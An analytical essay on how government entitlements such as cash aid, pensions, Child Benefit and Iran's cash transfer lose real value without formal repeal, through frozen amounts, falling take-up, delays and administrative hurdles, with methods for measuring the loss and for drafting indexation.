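# How guaranteed entitlements are eroded without being withdrawn, and whether careful drafting can prevent it

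## What it means to erode a guarantee without withdrawing it

Governments guarantee pensions, unemployment income, shelter, medical care and other benefits to people who meet stated conditions. Such a guarantee can remain law for decades while the people who rely on it receive less. Suppose a law sets a monthly payment at $1,000 and no later government cuts it. If prices rise by 3.5 percent a year, after ten years the payment buys what $709 bought at the start, and after twenty years it buys about half of what it did originally. Iran's national cash transfer lost value in the same way, but faster.

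An entitlement is a benefit that anyone who meets stated conditions has a right to claim. The allocator is the government, agency, contractor or AI system that decides what people actually receive under it. Formal revocation means openly repealing an entitlement or cutting its stated amount. Soft revocation means a fall in what an entitlement delivers while its stated terms stay the same, whether or not anyone intended it. By that definition, the $1,000 payment has undergone a soft revocation of one half.

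### Five ways a benefit loses value

The $1,000 payment lost value because it lacked indexation, a rule that automatically adjusts an amount to prices, wages or another measure. A government can leave out such a rule at the start, suspend it later, or choose a measure that rises more slowly than recipients' costs.

Making a benefit harder to claim reduces the number of people who get it. *Litigation Strategies for Addressing Bureaucratic Disentitlement* (Blasi, 1987–88) describes General Relief in Los Angeles County, a last-resort programme that gave homeless applicants hotel vouchers while they waited for a decision. The county turned away hundreds of them because they had no birth certificate or driver's licence, and welfare workers told interviewers that the demand for papers was stricter when there were more applicants. On December 12, 1983, a telephone survey found 206 vacancies in the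 voucher hotels. Eight days later a judge ordered the county to stop withholding shelter over missing papers, and in the first week of January there were fewer than twelve vacancies. Homeless applicants had the same formal right to shelter on both dates. Blasi was one of the applicants' lawyers, and the January count rests on his own knowledge, but the size of the change is hard to explain away.

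Delaying payment is a simpler way to erode a guarantee. A claimant who waits five months for a first payment, without back pay, loses five payments, though every later one arrives in full. Interrupting payments has the same effect. Los Angeles County later built a computer system that ended people's General Relief automatically unless a welfare worker stepped in. The county expected to save nearly $10 million and expected 75 to 80 percent of the people it cut off to reapply at once. Some of the saving presumably came from the time these people spent off the rolls.

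An allocator that owes a service rather than a sum of money can deliver a worse service. Lorne Sossin, a legal scholar, cites a 1987 New York case about a family with three children who spent nights in a windowless welfare office. The parents had plastic chairs, countertops and makeshift cots, and the children shared one crib. Officials were using the office as a stopgap to comply with a state directive.

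The last channel is a fall in the benefit relative to average wages. Suppose a pension starts at 40 percent of the average wage and rises exactly with prices. If wages grow 1.5 percent a year faster than prices, the pension will be worth about 26 percent of the average wage after thirty years. The pensioner can still buy everything the first payment bought, so whether this is a loss is debatable. But the pensioner is clearly less able to buy things that people must outbid each other to get, such as a home in a good location.

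### Where the idea comes from

In 1984 the political scientist Michael Lipsky named the administrative part of this erosion "bureaucratic disentitlement". In the passage that Blasi quotes, Lipsky describes public authorities reducing their obligations through actions and inactions in "the hidden recesses of routine or obscure decision making". Officials do not have to defend these decisions because they never announce them. Lipsky and Evelyn Brodkin had already examined one such routine, the "quality control" of welfare payments. If auditors check only for overpayments, staff learn to avoid paying too much and take less care over mistakes that hurt claimants.

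Ten years later Pierson (1994), in *Dismantling the Welfare State?*, asked why Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, who both came to power openly critical of the welfare state, had done so little to shrink it. Social spending stayed at roughly the same share of the economy in both countries. He began his answer by arguing that a cut imposes a concrete loss on an identifiable group in return for a small, uncertain gain to everyone else, and that people react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. Politicians can claim credit for expanding a programme, but when they cut one they have to try to avoid blame.

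A government that wants to cut benefits can divide the beneficiaries, compensate some of them, or hide the cuts, and Pierson thought hiding them was the most important strategy. To punish a politician, voters have to notice that they are worse off, connect this to a policy, and connect the policy to the person responsible. A government can interfere with any of these steps. It can spread a loss over many years, so that few people notice. It can cut what it pays hospitals and let them pass the cost on to patients. Or it can let local officials impose the cuts and take the blame. Pierson called the slow method "decrementalism", which covers both a benefit that falls behind prices and one that keeps up with prices but grows more slowly than the economy. A change to an indexation rule may save only 1 or 2 percent in its first year, but the savings grow every year without further government action.

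This account may overstate how harshly voters punish parties for cutting benefits. *Dismantling the Welfare State? after Twenty-five years* (Jensen, Wenzelburger and Zohlnhöfer, 2019) cites several studies that did not find systematic punishment. Those studies could not allow for how well governments had hidden the cuts, however, so the lack of punishment may only mean that the hiding worked. Jensen et al. also see convincing evidence that policymakers have mostly behaved as if cuts could cost them the next election, and Pierson's argument about concealment requires only that they fear this.

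Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, accepted that most American programmes had survived but argued that this revealed little about their effects. Earlier researchers had looked for changes in the rules, while Hacker examined what the rules did for people as work, families and medical costs changed. He used the term "policy drift" for a change in a policy's effects that occurs because circumstances change and its rules do not. Hacker made this idea central to his account, though Hall (2015), in *Social Policy-Making for the Long Term*, finds it already present in parts of Pierson's book.

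Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, is the clearest case. It was too popular for its opponents to dismantle, but medical costs rose much faster than its spending, and people on Medicare came to spend a larger share of their income on medical care than when Congress created the programme in 1965. The share of workers with health insurance from their own employer also fell, from 66 percent in 1979 to 54 percent in 1998, while federal rules hardly changed. Over roughly the same decades, unemployment benefits, food stamps and cash aid to poor families all lost value after inflation. A programme can therefore look stable, keeping its name and rules, while it covers a shrinking part of the risk that people face. Hacker called this "risk privatization", because families bear the risk that the programme no longer covers.

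Jensen and colleagues note that by no means all scholars would count a failure to respond to new risks as retrenchment, and Hacker concedes that a welfare state need not automatically adjust to every one. For someone drafting a guarantee, the answer depends on what was promised. A programme that pays a fixed sum toward a hospital bill still meets its terms when hospital bills double. But it no longer serves its founders' purpose, and a patient who relied on it for protection against ruinous bills has lost real protection. Unless the founders wrote that purpose down, the patient will have trouble showing that anyone owed them that protection.

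Drift can also expand a programme while its rules stay the same, as happened with welfare and disability insurance, two of the four American cases in Galvin and Hacker's *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (2020). Galvin and Hacker use "drift" only where neither the rules nor their interpretation changes. The Los Angeles officials who became stricter about papers when the queue grew changed how they applied a rule, so their case is not drift in this sense. The term "soft revocation" covers both erosion through drift and erosion through changes in how rules are applied.

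### Why erosion is easier than repeal

Repealing an entitlement requires a vote, and in the United States so many people and bodies can block a bill that abolishing a large programme is extremely difficult, as Farrell (2005) explains in *Layering and Drift*, a short commentary on Hacker. The same obstacles make it hard to raise a benefit to keep up with prices. Opponents who could never win a vote to halve the benefit may easily be able to stop a vote to update it, and if they do so for long enough, rising prices will have the same effect as the cut.

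Erosion also has no single date, whereas a repeal gives newspapers an event to report and lawyers a decision to challenge. The $1,000 payment loses a little under $3 of its buying power in its first month and about as much in the next, so no month is a better time to protest than any other. To show that they have lost anything, recipients must argue about what they would have received if somebody had acted, which Galvin and Hacker identify as one reason why voters seldom lead the fight against drift.

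Often there is no identifiable loser either. When a government stops building public housing, current tenants keep their homes. The losers are people who would have moved in ten years later, and they don't yet know they will be affected. Pierson found this tactic particularly effective in Britain and the United States. Even when the losers are known, losing a few dollars a month gives each of them little reason to join a campaign, although their combined loss may be very large.

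Drift can build pressure for change as new groups form around the problems it creates. Two of Galvin and Hacker's four cases, health care and welfare, eventually led to major legislation. But this tends to take a long time, and a later correction does not by itself compensate the people who went without in the meantime.

### Neglect and intent

Some erosion is deliberate. A little-noticed clause in the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, a 1974 federal law on workplace benefits, exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly. Large employers moved to such plans. Hacker argues that they then only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, and they did. In 1984, a senior welfare official in Los Angeles told a public meeting that the application process "was designed to be rough".

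Admissions like that are rare, and much erosion happens without anyone intending it. Legislators may have other priorities, or may lack the votes for an update that most of them favour. The clerk whose auditors count only overpayments may become too strict without wishing any claimant harm.

All these cases harm the recipient equally, because the rent is due whatever the reason for the shortfall. The definition of soft revocation therefore leaves out intent. This also means that anyone judging an existing guarantee does not have to prove a motive, which an allocator can nearly always deny.

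Intent does matter when choosing a remedy. If legislators forget to raise a payment, a clause that raises it automatically solves the problem, because nobody is trying to get around the clause. But an allocator that wants to spend less will comply with the clause and look for savings in a part of the benefit the clause does not cover.

### What a text can pin down

Economists who study contracts call a term verifiable if an outside judge can establish whether someone has kept it, and so can enforce it. A promise of "$1,000 on the first of each month" can be verified from a bank statement. "Considerate care" is much harder to verify, because the patient and the nurse may both know that the care was careless without either being able to prove it in court.

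An incomplete contract is an agreement that leaves some situations or some aspects of performance unspecified. Nearly all contracts are incomplete to some degree, because the parties cannot foresee everything, writing down every case takes more effort than it is worth, and terms that no judge could check are of little use. Entitlements have the same kinds of gaps, although they are not literally contracts, since their recipients did not negotiate them and a legislature can usually amend them alone. The law behind the $1,000 payment did not provide for a situation, rising prices, and a duty to shelter a family that does not mention beds leaves out an aspect of performance. In both cases, the allocator can deliver less without breaking any term that a judge could enforce.

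Specifying an entitlement in more detail protects it up to a point. Hacker observes that public pensions based on detailed formulae leave officials little discretion, while tax breaks for workplace benefits let employers decide what to offer and to whom. Yet in Hacker's scheme, drift is most likely when a programme is hard to change from within and the political system also makes it hard to amend. A precise formula prevents a hostile official from paying less, but it also keeps producing the same figure when prices or medical costs change. An indexation clause corrects this only for the changes its drafters anticipated.

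In Los Angeles, a settlement in one of the lawsuits over General Relief raised the grant by 37 percent over two years. Within months of the increase, Blasi reports, the county introduced a form that recipients had to submit every month to stay eligible, a computer system to cut them off within one day of a missed appointment, and a list of tasks for homeless applicants to complete in their first seven days, including four days of work and five attempts in person to find a job. The litigation still achieved a good deal, as the number of homeless applicants the county helped rose from 1,954 in January 1984 to 5,603 in December 1988. But the higher grant had given officials a stronger reason to keep people off the rolls, and the settlement had not taken away their means of doing so. Anyone who drafts a pension, a right to shelter or a guaranteed income for a time after full automation faces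 the same difficulty, and it is an open question whether any text could be precise enough to stop an allocator that gains by delivering less.

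## How to measure whether a guarantee has lost value

To find out whether a guarantee has lost value, an auditor compares what eligible people get now with what they got at an earlier date. The auditor should choose that date and write down what the guarantee was for before looking at any figures, because an auditor who has seen them can pick whichever starting date gives the preferred answer. The auditor then counts everyone who qualifies, measures each channel of erosion separately and combines the results. Finally, the auditor looks for innocent explanations, such as a fall in need.

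### Choosing the baseline

Cash aid to poor American families shows how much the starting point matters. Until 1996, any family that met its state's rules had a legal right to this aid. Congress then replaced the programme with Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which gives each state a fixed grant and families no right to payment. Researchers have measured this case unusually well, but it is not a pure case of soft revocation, because the new law formally ended the right to aid and also brought in time limits and stricter work requirements.

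The number of people who received the aid at some point in the year fell by almost four-fifths, from about 18.0 million in 1994 to 3.8 million in 2018, according to *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families*, a report for the US Congress (Falk 2023). However, 1994 was the highest year on record, and the rise before it came largely from the economy and changes in families, not from easier access. Comparing later caseloads with 1994 therefore counts some of the fall in need as erosion. The share of eligible people who received the aid is a fairer measure because it allows for changes in need. It fell by two-thirds, from 79 to 26 percent.

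A sensible baseline is the date when legislators last deliberately set the benefit, because that is when they decided what it should be worth. Averaging a few years around that date reduces the effect of any unusual year. Repeating the calculation from another date shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice of baseline.

The stated purpose against which a guarantee is measured can affect the result as much as the comparison date does. TANF's goals include ending parents' dependence on benefits and helping needy families to care for children at home. A shrinking caseload counts as progress towards ending dependence, but it is hard to reconcile with helping needy families when most eligible people in many states receive nothing.

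### Counting everyone who qualifies

Governments rarely have a list of people who could claim a benefit but don't, so researchers usually estimate who qualifies by applying the benefit's rules to the income and circumstances of families in a household survey. Take-up is the number of people who receive the benefit divided by the number who qualify. Mitton, Vella and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in Child Benefit take-up in the UK since 2008*, used this method for Child Benefit, which once went to nearly all British families with children. They found that take-up fell from 96 percent in 2008 to 81 percent in 2023. Both numbers in the fraction can be wrong, because people forget or confuse the benefits they receive, and errors in reported income lead researchers to misjudge which families qualify.

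The British tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), reports a smaller fall in take-up, from 97 percent in 2012 to 87 percent in 2025 (*Child Benefit Statistics*, 2026). The estimates differ mainly because HMRC counts children as covered even when their parents claim the benefit but decline the payments. Since 2013, parents with high incomes have been able to do this to avoid a tax charge that takes back some or all of the benefit. In August 2025, 7.55 million families were claiming Child Benefit but only 6.87 million were receiving any money.

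Many of the families who did not receive the benefit would have had to repay it, so their loss comes from the tax charge, which Parliament enacted openly. Take-up also fell among families who did not owe the charge, and this is better evidence of soft revocation. By 2023 only 80 percent of those with one child received the benefit, and Mitton and colleagues estimate that families outside the charge did not claim £1.77 billion that year.

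An auditor also has to decide which year's eligibility rules to use. The British government kept the income threshold for the High Income Child Benefit Charge at £50,000 from 2013 to 2024, and as wages rose, the share of claimants affected doubled from 13 to 26 percent. If the auditor applies each year's rules to that year's families, the calculation omits those who lose eligibility this way. The auditor can avoid this by applying one year's rules to another year's population. The US Government Accountability Office's *Temporary Assistance For Needy Families* (2010) applied the 2005 eligibility rules for cash aid to the families of 1995 and found that only about 1 percent fewer would have qualified than under the 1995 rules.

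A guarantee can cover fewer of the people it was meant to protect even if its rules stay the same. American unemployment benefits exclude independent contractors. *Litigating Policy Drift* (2023), an article on how courts treat outdated rules, cites surveys in which contractors make up as much as 15 percent of workers. If contractors replace employees, take-up among eligible workers can stay high while more people lose their income without any protection. The auditor therefore also needs to count everyone who faces the risk the guarantee was meant to cover.

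### Combining the losses

A simple formula brings the channels together:

Delivered value per eligible person = nominal amount ÷ price level × take-up × delay factor × quality factor

The price level and the three factors all equal 1 at the baseline, so the take-up factor is today's take-up divided by baseline take-up. If people qualify for different amounts, the auditor should measure take-up in money. The UK Department for Work and Pensions' *Background information and methodology for financial year ending 2024* (2025) distinguishes "caseload take-up", the share of eligible people who receive a benefit, from "expenditure take-up", the share of the money due that reaches them. The expenditure figure gives someone who misses out on £100 a week twenty times the weight of someone who misses out on £5, while the caseload figure counts them equally.

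Suppose a benefit stays at $1,000 a month for ten years while prices rise by 3 percent a year. Take-up falls from 95 to 85 percent, and payments start to arrive 60 days late. Recipients borrow at 36 percent a year to cover the wait, which costs them 36 × 60 ÷ 365, or about 5.9 percent of what they borrow. The delay factor is therefore 1 ÷ 1.059, or 0.944. A fifth of the benefit is a service that is now worth a quarter less, so the quality factor is 1 − (0.2 × 0.25), or 0.95.

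| Change over ten years | Calculation | Value left |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | $1,000 |
| Prices rise 3 percent a year | ÷ 1.344 | $744 |
| Take-up falls from 95 to 85 percent | × 0.895 | $666 |
| Payments arrive 60 days late | × 0.944 | $629 |
| A fifth of the benefit is worth a quarter less | × 0.95 | $597 |

Eligible people have lost about 40 percent of the benefit's value, although no legislator has voted for a cut.

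Relative value is this result divided by the factor by which average real income has grown. If average real income grows 5 percent a year, which is very fast for a rich country, it rises by a factor of 1.629 over the decade, and the relative value of the benefit is about $367. At 1.5 percent a year, the relative value would be $515. An auditor should report relative value separately, since people disagree about whether falling behind others is a loss.

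The GAO's figures allow a rough version of this calculation for American cash aid. Between 1995 and 2005 average benefits fell by 17 percent, because many states did not raise them with inflation, and the share of eligible families taking part fell from 84 to 40 percent. Multiplying 0.83 by 40 ÷ 84 gives 0.40, so in 2005 the aid delivered about 40 percent as much per eligible family as in 1995. The true loss was probably somewhat smaller, because families who stayed out of the programme tended to have higher incomes and would have qualified for smaller payments.

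### What the single figure hides

Nobody in the example receives $597. At the start, 95 of every 100 eligible people got $1,000 and 5 got nothing; now 85 get about $667 and 15 get nothing. National averages can also hide large differences between places. In 2016–18 fewer than 10 percent of eligible people received cash aid in seven American states, while more than half did in California, New York, Oregon and the District of Columbia. In Michigan the rate had fallen from 93 to 16 percent in about two decades. An audit should therefore report how many people get nothing and break the results down by place and type of household.

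The formula also treats the channels as independent, but a smaller benefit gives people less reason to claim it. Falk finds that states with lower maximum payments tend to have lower receipt rates (correlation 0.44). In Britain, the real value of Child Benefit and its take-up fell together (correlation 0.96), though any two things that decline over the same years will be strongly correlated. If part of the fall in take-up is a response to inflation, the $256 lost to prices in the example understates the harm done by leaving out indexation. Channels can also overlap. When a frozen budget makes a service worse, the price step already includes some of the loss, so the quality factor should cover only the rest.

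The amount attributed to each channel depends on the order in which the steps are calculated. Lower take-up accounts for $78 of the loss in the table, but would account for $105 if it came first. An auditor can avoid this by using logarithms, which give each channel the same share in any order. Prices then account for 57 percent of the loss, take-up for 22 percent, delay for 11 percent and quality for 10 percent.

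Some of the inputs are much more reliable than others. Price indexes have known errors, but they are public. The loss from delay depends on the person. Someone who can draw on savings that earn 5 percent interest loses less than 1 percent of a payment that comes 60 days late, while a tenant evicted in the meantime loses far more than the interest. The auditor should also count the whole wait, because official figures can omit part of it, as India's did for its rural job guarantee. The quality factor is a judgment. If one auditor thinks the service in the example has lost a tenth of its worth and another thinks it has lost two-fifths, their totals will be $616 and $578. These totals are close only because the service is a fifth of the benefit. For a guarantee of nursing care, the same disagreement would affect the entire amount.

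### False signs of erosion

A caseload can shrink because fewer families need help or because fewer eligible families receive it. The number of American families receiving cash aid in an average month fell from 4.8 million in 1995 to 2.13 million in 2005, while the number who qualified fell from 5.69 million to 5.27 million. If 84 percent of eligible families had still received aid in 2005, as in 1995, the caseload would have been about 4.45 million. The fall in eligibility explains only about 0.35 million of the 2.67 million drop. GAO calculated that lower participation accounted for the remaining 87 percent.

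Parolin (2021), in *Decomposing the decline of cash assistance in the United States*, tested the innocent explanation differently, by measuring how much of the fall in spending on cash assistance since 1993 came from population changes, such as more single mothers having jobs. These changes explained only 22 percent of the fall. Lower participation accounted for 52 percent of the whole decline, lower benefits for 27 percent and reduced need for 21 percent. In a summary for the Stone Center (2020), Parolin attributes the lower participation to federal and state policies designed to restrict access. The calculation only rules out population change as the main cause, but the GAO cites several studies with strong evidence that work requirements reduced caseloads.

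A recession provides another test, because need rises sharply within a year or two. After the 2008 financial crisis, the number of Americans eligible for cash aid climbed almost to its level before the 1996 law, but the number of recipients rose only about 30 percent as much, a gap that falling need cannot explain.

The number of families receiving British Child Benefit fell from more than 7.9 million in 2012–13 to fewer than 7.3 million in 2019–20. *The impact of the pandemic on child benefit take-up*, from the OBR, Britain's official budget forecaster, attributes the fall to fewer births as well as lower take-up. Judging the benefit by its caseload alone would therefore overstate how much of the fall came from eligible families not receiving it.

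Another programme may also have taken over the guarantee's purpose. Child poverty in the United States, measured against a fixed standard of living and counting taxes and non-cash benefits, fell from 25 percent in 1994 to 13 percent in 2018, while cash aid shrank. If the purpose was to reduce child poverty, other support more than made up for the loss. But much of the new support went to working families, so it was a poor substitute for a guarantee of cash to parents without earnings. GAO found that 11 percent of eligible families who did not receive cash aid in 2005 had no work, no means-tested disability benefits and very low incomes.

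Official statistics can also miss erosion, especially when they cover only successful claimants. If people with small entitlements stop applying, the average payment per recipient goes up, and the benefit looks more generous. DWP's *Income-related benefits* states that the department cannot currently estimate take-up of Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age on low incomes. Its published counts leave out eligible people who never claim. Independent researchers can fill such gaps. *Unclaimed Support* (Popova, Vella and colleagues, 2026) does so by comparing survey reports of receipt with simulated entitlements.

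### Telling intent from neglect

After measuring a loss, an auditor still needs records of what officials knew, wanted and refused to do to establish why it happened. Legislators who fix an amount in money can expect inflation to erode it, so their choice is better evidence of intent than a failure to foresee a new technology. Voting down an update is stronger evidence of intent than never getting round to one, as *Litigating Policy Drift* argues. But many proposals fail before they reach a committee hearing, so the auditor should look for lobbying and withdrawn bills as well as votes. Hacker gives the example of American health reform in the early 1990s, which opponents defeated while private coverage was shrinking.

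Internal savings targets are useful evidence if they concern the loss in question. According to Mitton and colleagues, British officials set savings targets for Child Benefit while the government publicly justified the 2013 charge on grounds of fairness. The targets show that the government wanted to spend less on the benefit, but not that it wanted families who owed no charge to stop claiming. A forecast that relies on eligible people going unpaid is stronger evidence. Los Angeles County forecast that most people its computer cut off would reapply at once, which suggests officials knew these people still qualified.

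Financial incentives can explain why an allocator might want fewer recipients, but they do not prove that it acted on them. Under TANF, a state that pays fewer families can spend the money on other services and can also meet its federal work target more easily. In fiscal year 2020, 26 states met their main target solely because they had reduced the number of families on aid. A congressional committee endorsed this incentive in 1995, which is documentary evidence of what the designers wanted, but separate evidence is needed to show whether each state acted on it.

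When a government tries to stop a guarantee's decline, that is evidence that it did not intend the decline. The British government began advertising Pension Credit, a top-up for poor pensioners, on television and radio in 2022, which makes it less likely that ministers wanted pensioners to miss out. Take-up still fell from 65 to 62 percent in 2023/24, and 950,000 eligible families were going without the money, according to Credit Connect's *Up to £2.5bn Pension Credit goes unclaimed by 950,000 eligible families* (2025).

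## Choosing the amount and the rule that adjusts it

In the worked example of the $1,000 benefit, rising prices caused more than half of the loss. A drafter can guard against rising prices more easily than against a strict clerk or a careless nurse, because prices are public and the adjustment can be calculated. The text has to state an amount and a rule for changing it. The amount can be a fixed sum of money, a sum that rises with prices, a sum that rises with wages, or a quantity of goods.

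### Four ways to state an amount

If the sum is fixed, the recipient bears the full cost of inflation, and the allocator's real cost falls every year without anyone deciding that it should. If the sum rises with prices, the allocator bears that cost. The recipient can then buy the same things in good years and bad, but gets no share of economic growth. In a recession, taxpayers whose incomes have fallen have to finance a benefit that has not shrunk.

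Tying the sum to wages gives recipients a share of growth but also exposes them to falls in real wages, as in many countries in 2022, when prices rose faster than pay. If the promise is of goods, such as a monthly ration of flour, the allocator must pay whatever they cost, but the recipient bears the risk that they will run short, get worse or go out of use. A guaranteed supply of coal, for example, is worth little to a household that has since installed a heat pump.

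| Amount | Who bears inflation | Who gets the growth | What happens in a recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed money | Recipient | Everyone else | Payment stays the same, and buys more if prices fall |
| Tied to prices | Allocator | Everyone else | Buying power holds, and taxpayers carry the cost |
| Tied to wages | Recipient, if prices outrun wages | Shared | Recipient loses if real wages fall |
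| Fixed quantity of goods | Allocator | Everyone else | Supply holds unless goods run short |

If prices rise at a rate π each year, a fixed payment is worth 1/(1+π)^t of its original value after t years. Its half-life, the time it takes to lose half its value, is ln 2 ÷ ln(1+π) years. Dividing 70 by the inflation rate in percent gives nearly the same answer when inflation is low.

| Annual inflation | Half-life of a fixed sum | Value left after ten years |
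|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 years | 82 percent |
| 3 percent | 23 years | 74 percent |
| 5 percent | 14 years | 61 percent |
| 10 percent | 7.3 years | 39 percent |
| 20 percent | 3.8 years | 16 percent |
| 40 percent | 2.1 years | 3 percent |

Many central banks aim for inflation of 2 percent. Even if they succeed, a fixed pension promised to someone aged 30 will have lost half its value by the time that person turns 65. Over longer periods a fixed sum can become a token, like the treaty annuity that Canada froze at $4 a person in 1875.

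### Rent paid in grain

An English Act of 1576 dealt with this problem by requiring the colleges of Oxford and Cambridge, along with Eton and Winchester, to set a third of the rent on their leases in wheat or malt. Tenants could deliver the grain or pay its current price at the nearest market.

Citing the jurist William Blackstone, Adam Smith reported two centuries later in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that the grain third was bringing in nearly twice as much as the other two-thirds, which colleges still collected as fixed sums of money. If a college's rent was £30 in 1576, with £10 of it in grain, then by Smith's time the money part still came to £20, while the grain part brought in about £40. The price of grain had therefore risen about fourfold, and the money part had lost about three-quarters of its value. With a third of its rent indexed, the college received about £60 in all, half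 of the £120 it needed to buy as much grain as the whole rent had bought in 1576.

The rule worked for so long because nobody had to renew it and neither side controlled the market price. But Smith also saw that, although grain held its value better than silver from century to century, silver was steadier from year to year because the price of grain jumped after a bad harvest. A college could wait for prices to settle, but the swings would have been harder to bear for a tenant farmer who owed more money after a poor crop, or a poor family whose income fell whenever grain was cheap. A modern consumer price index reduces such swings by averaging the prices of hundreds of goods and services.

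### Iran's cash transfer

In December 2010 Iran sharply raised the prices of fuel, electricity, water and bread, which the state had kept very low, and began paying nearly all its citizens a monthly sum in compensation. The payment was 455,000 rials a person, or $45 at the official exchange rate (Karshenas and Tabatabai 2019, *Universal Basic Income by Default*). An average-sized household received the equivalent of two-thirds of the minimum wage. The programme did not guarantee the payment's real value, and governments left the amount unchanged for years. By 2017 consumer prices in Iranian cities had risen to 3.3 times their 2010 level, so the payment had kept only 30 percent of its value. Inflation had averaged nearly 19 percent a year, a rate that halves the value of a fixed sum about every four years.

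Open cuts were much harder to carry out. In April 2016 parliament passed a law that implied removing some 24 million recipients. The government delayed and removed no more than 5 million, of whom it had to restore 1.5 million after they complained. In 2018 it planned to exclude millions more, then quietly dropped the plan after unrest in about a hundred cities. Inflation meanwhile reduced everybody's payment without any official having to list who would lose. Karshenas and Tabatabai conclude that a universal payment is very hard to stop once started, but that a government can let inflation gradually make it negligible if it never framed the payment as a right to a basic income.

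Enami and Lustig (2018), in *Inflation and the Erosion of the Poverty Reduction Impact*, estimated how the loss affected poverty. They compared the share of Iranians who were poor with the transfer to the share who would have been poor without it, and tracked the difference over five years in which prices rose by 136.5 percent. The transfer's contribution to reducing poverty fell by about 40 percent, from 11.3 to 6.4 percentage points, according to their summary for Economic Research Forum's *Poverty reduction efforts in Iran*. In rural areas, where the transfer had reduced poverty most, its contribution fell from 21.9 to 11.0 points.

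This design separates the transfer's effect from other causes of poverty, such as the international sanctions that hit Iran in the same years. It also assumes people would have earned the same without the transfer, so it measures only the direct effect. Enami and Lustig say the transfer lost nearly half its real value, but the loss was somewhat larger, since a price rise of 136.5 percent leaves an unchanged payment with 42 percent of its value. The transfer's effect on poverty shrank less than its real value did, presumably because the original sum had lifted some families well above the poverty line and the smaller one still kept them over it.

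They proposed to stop paying the richest 40 percent of Iranians and use the money to double payments to the poorest 40 percent. They argued that, without a bigger budget, only better targeting could restore the original effect. The change would also have turned a soft revocation for everyone into a formal revocation for 40 percent of the population, a step that successive governments had already found too dangerous to take.

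By 2021 the original payment was worth about $1.50 at market exchange rates, according to *Social protection in Iran* (Haji Hosseini and Bilo, 2022). Dollar values exaggerate the loss somewhat, because the rial fell faster than prices in Iranian shops rose. In May 2022 the government raised the payment to 4 million rials a month (about $14) for the poorest 30% of the population and 3 million (about $10) for the next 60%. But the increase compensated for the removal of subsidies on some basic foods, so part of it only replaced help people had already been getting. The new amounts were again fixed in rials, and by April 2025 they were worth between $3.74 and $5, according to *As economy struggles, Pezeshkian eyes reining in cash handouts* (Sinaiee, 2025).

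In January 2026 Iran's government ended a scheme that gave importers cheap dollars, and introduced a monthly voucher of 10 million rials a person, worth about $7. The older cash payments were to continue alongside it, according to *Iran Moves to End Preferential Exchange Rates* by NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group. The minimum wage was roughly $100 a month, according to Arab News' *Iranians to receive monthly payment amid economic woes, protests*. A family of four would therefore have received vouchers worth about 28 percent of the minimum wage, compared with the two-thirds that the cash transfer had provided in 2010. Fortune (2026) put food inflation at 64 percent in January 2026.

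The voucher paid for food and other basic goods, but its amount was fixed in rials, so shoppers bore every price increase. Within a month it was worth $6.25, by the exchange rate in bne IntelliNews' *Iran launches second phase of electronic ration card scheme* (2026). By September the rial had fallen to about 2.2 million to the dollar, making 10 million rials worth about $4.50. Iran International cites official figures showing that food prices in July were 134 percent higher than a year earlier. After a year of such inflation, a fixed voucher buys 57 percent less food. If the government had promised a certain weight of chicken and rice, it would have had to cover the price increases itself.

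Peyman Falsafi, a member of parliament, complained in July that the government had lengthened the list of goods instead of raising the voucher's value. Radio Farda's *غلبه گرانی بر ارزش کالابرگ* reported that the list had grown from 11 items to dozens, including pizza cheese and, in some places, mineral water. A longer list gives people more choice but does not help a family that already spends the whole voucher on bread and oil. In late October the government said it was preparing a larger voucher, according to Republika's *Blokade AS Cekik Ekonomi, Iran Siapkan Kupon Pangan Lebih Besar* (2026).

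Iran's government made the main increases when it needed people to accept higher prices. It introduced the transfer in 2010 when it raised energy prices, added a second payment in 2019 after a rise in fuel prices set off protests, raised the amounts in 2022 when it cut food subsidies, and added the voucher in 2026 when it ended the cheap dollars. Between those times it had much less reason to restore the value lost to inflation, and no rule required it to.

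### American amounts frozen in dollars

Inflation can do the same damage in a rich country with stable prices, but it takes longer. The federal grant for TANF, the American cash aid programme, has stayed at about $16.5 billion a year since 1996. It has since lost more than half its value, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress, States Have Eroded TANF Programs for 30 Years*. Average inflation of only 2.3 percent a year is enough to halve the real value of a fixed sum in thirty years.

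The Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) Block Grant* explains that the 1996 law fixed the amounts only until 2002, so Congress did not plan a thirty-year freeze. Congress has never fully reauthorised the programme since, and each extension has kept the old amounts, most recently to December 31, 2026. The drafters had in effect chosen what would happen if later legislators could not agree, perhaps without thinking of it as a choice.

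The grant is also a fixed total that states divide among a changing number of people. The Congressional Research Service's *PRWORA at 30* (2026) notes that each state's share still reflects what it spent in the early to mid-1990s, so states whose populations have grown receive less for each poor child. Indexing the total to prices would not have solved this. A drafter who guarantees a total rather than an amount per person has to adjust it for the number of people as well as for prices.

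The frozen grant explains only part of the fall in the value of families' benefits. Thirteen states have either cut their cash benefits or never raised them since 1996. Those benefits have lost nearly 53 percent of their value where they stayed the same, and more where they were cut. Another thirty states raised theirs by less than inflation, for an average loss of 25 percent. But the fall in the number of recipients had freed a good deal of money, which many states spent on other things. Basic cash assistance fell from 71 percent of federal and state TANF spending at the start of the program to less than a quarter in fiscal year 2024. At the end of that year, states also held almost $8 billion in unused grants. Many of them could have kept benefits level with prices if they had made that a priority.

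Freezing a threshold can be as harmful as freezing a payment. Supplemental Security Income (SSI) pays a monthly sum to older and disabled Americans who have very little money. A single recipient may own no more than $2,000 in countable assets, such as savings, and a couple no more than $3,000. Congress set the limits at $1,500 and $2,250 in 1972 and last raised them in 1989, as the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *The Case for Updating SSI Asset Limits* recounts. If the original limits had kept up with prices, they would now be $11,891 and $17,836, according to AARP's *How a Social Security-Run Safety Net Program Keeps Recipients From Getting Ahead*. The single person's limit is therefore worth about a sixth of its original value. It has lost more than 60 percent of its value since 1989 alone, because prices have risen about 2.7-fold.

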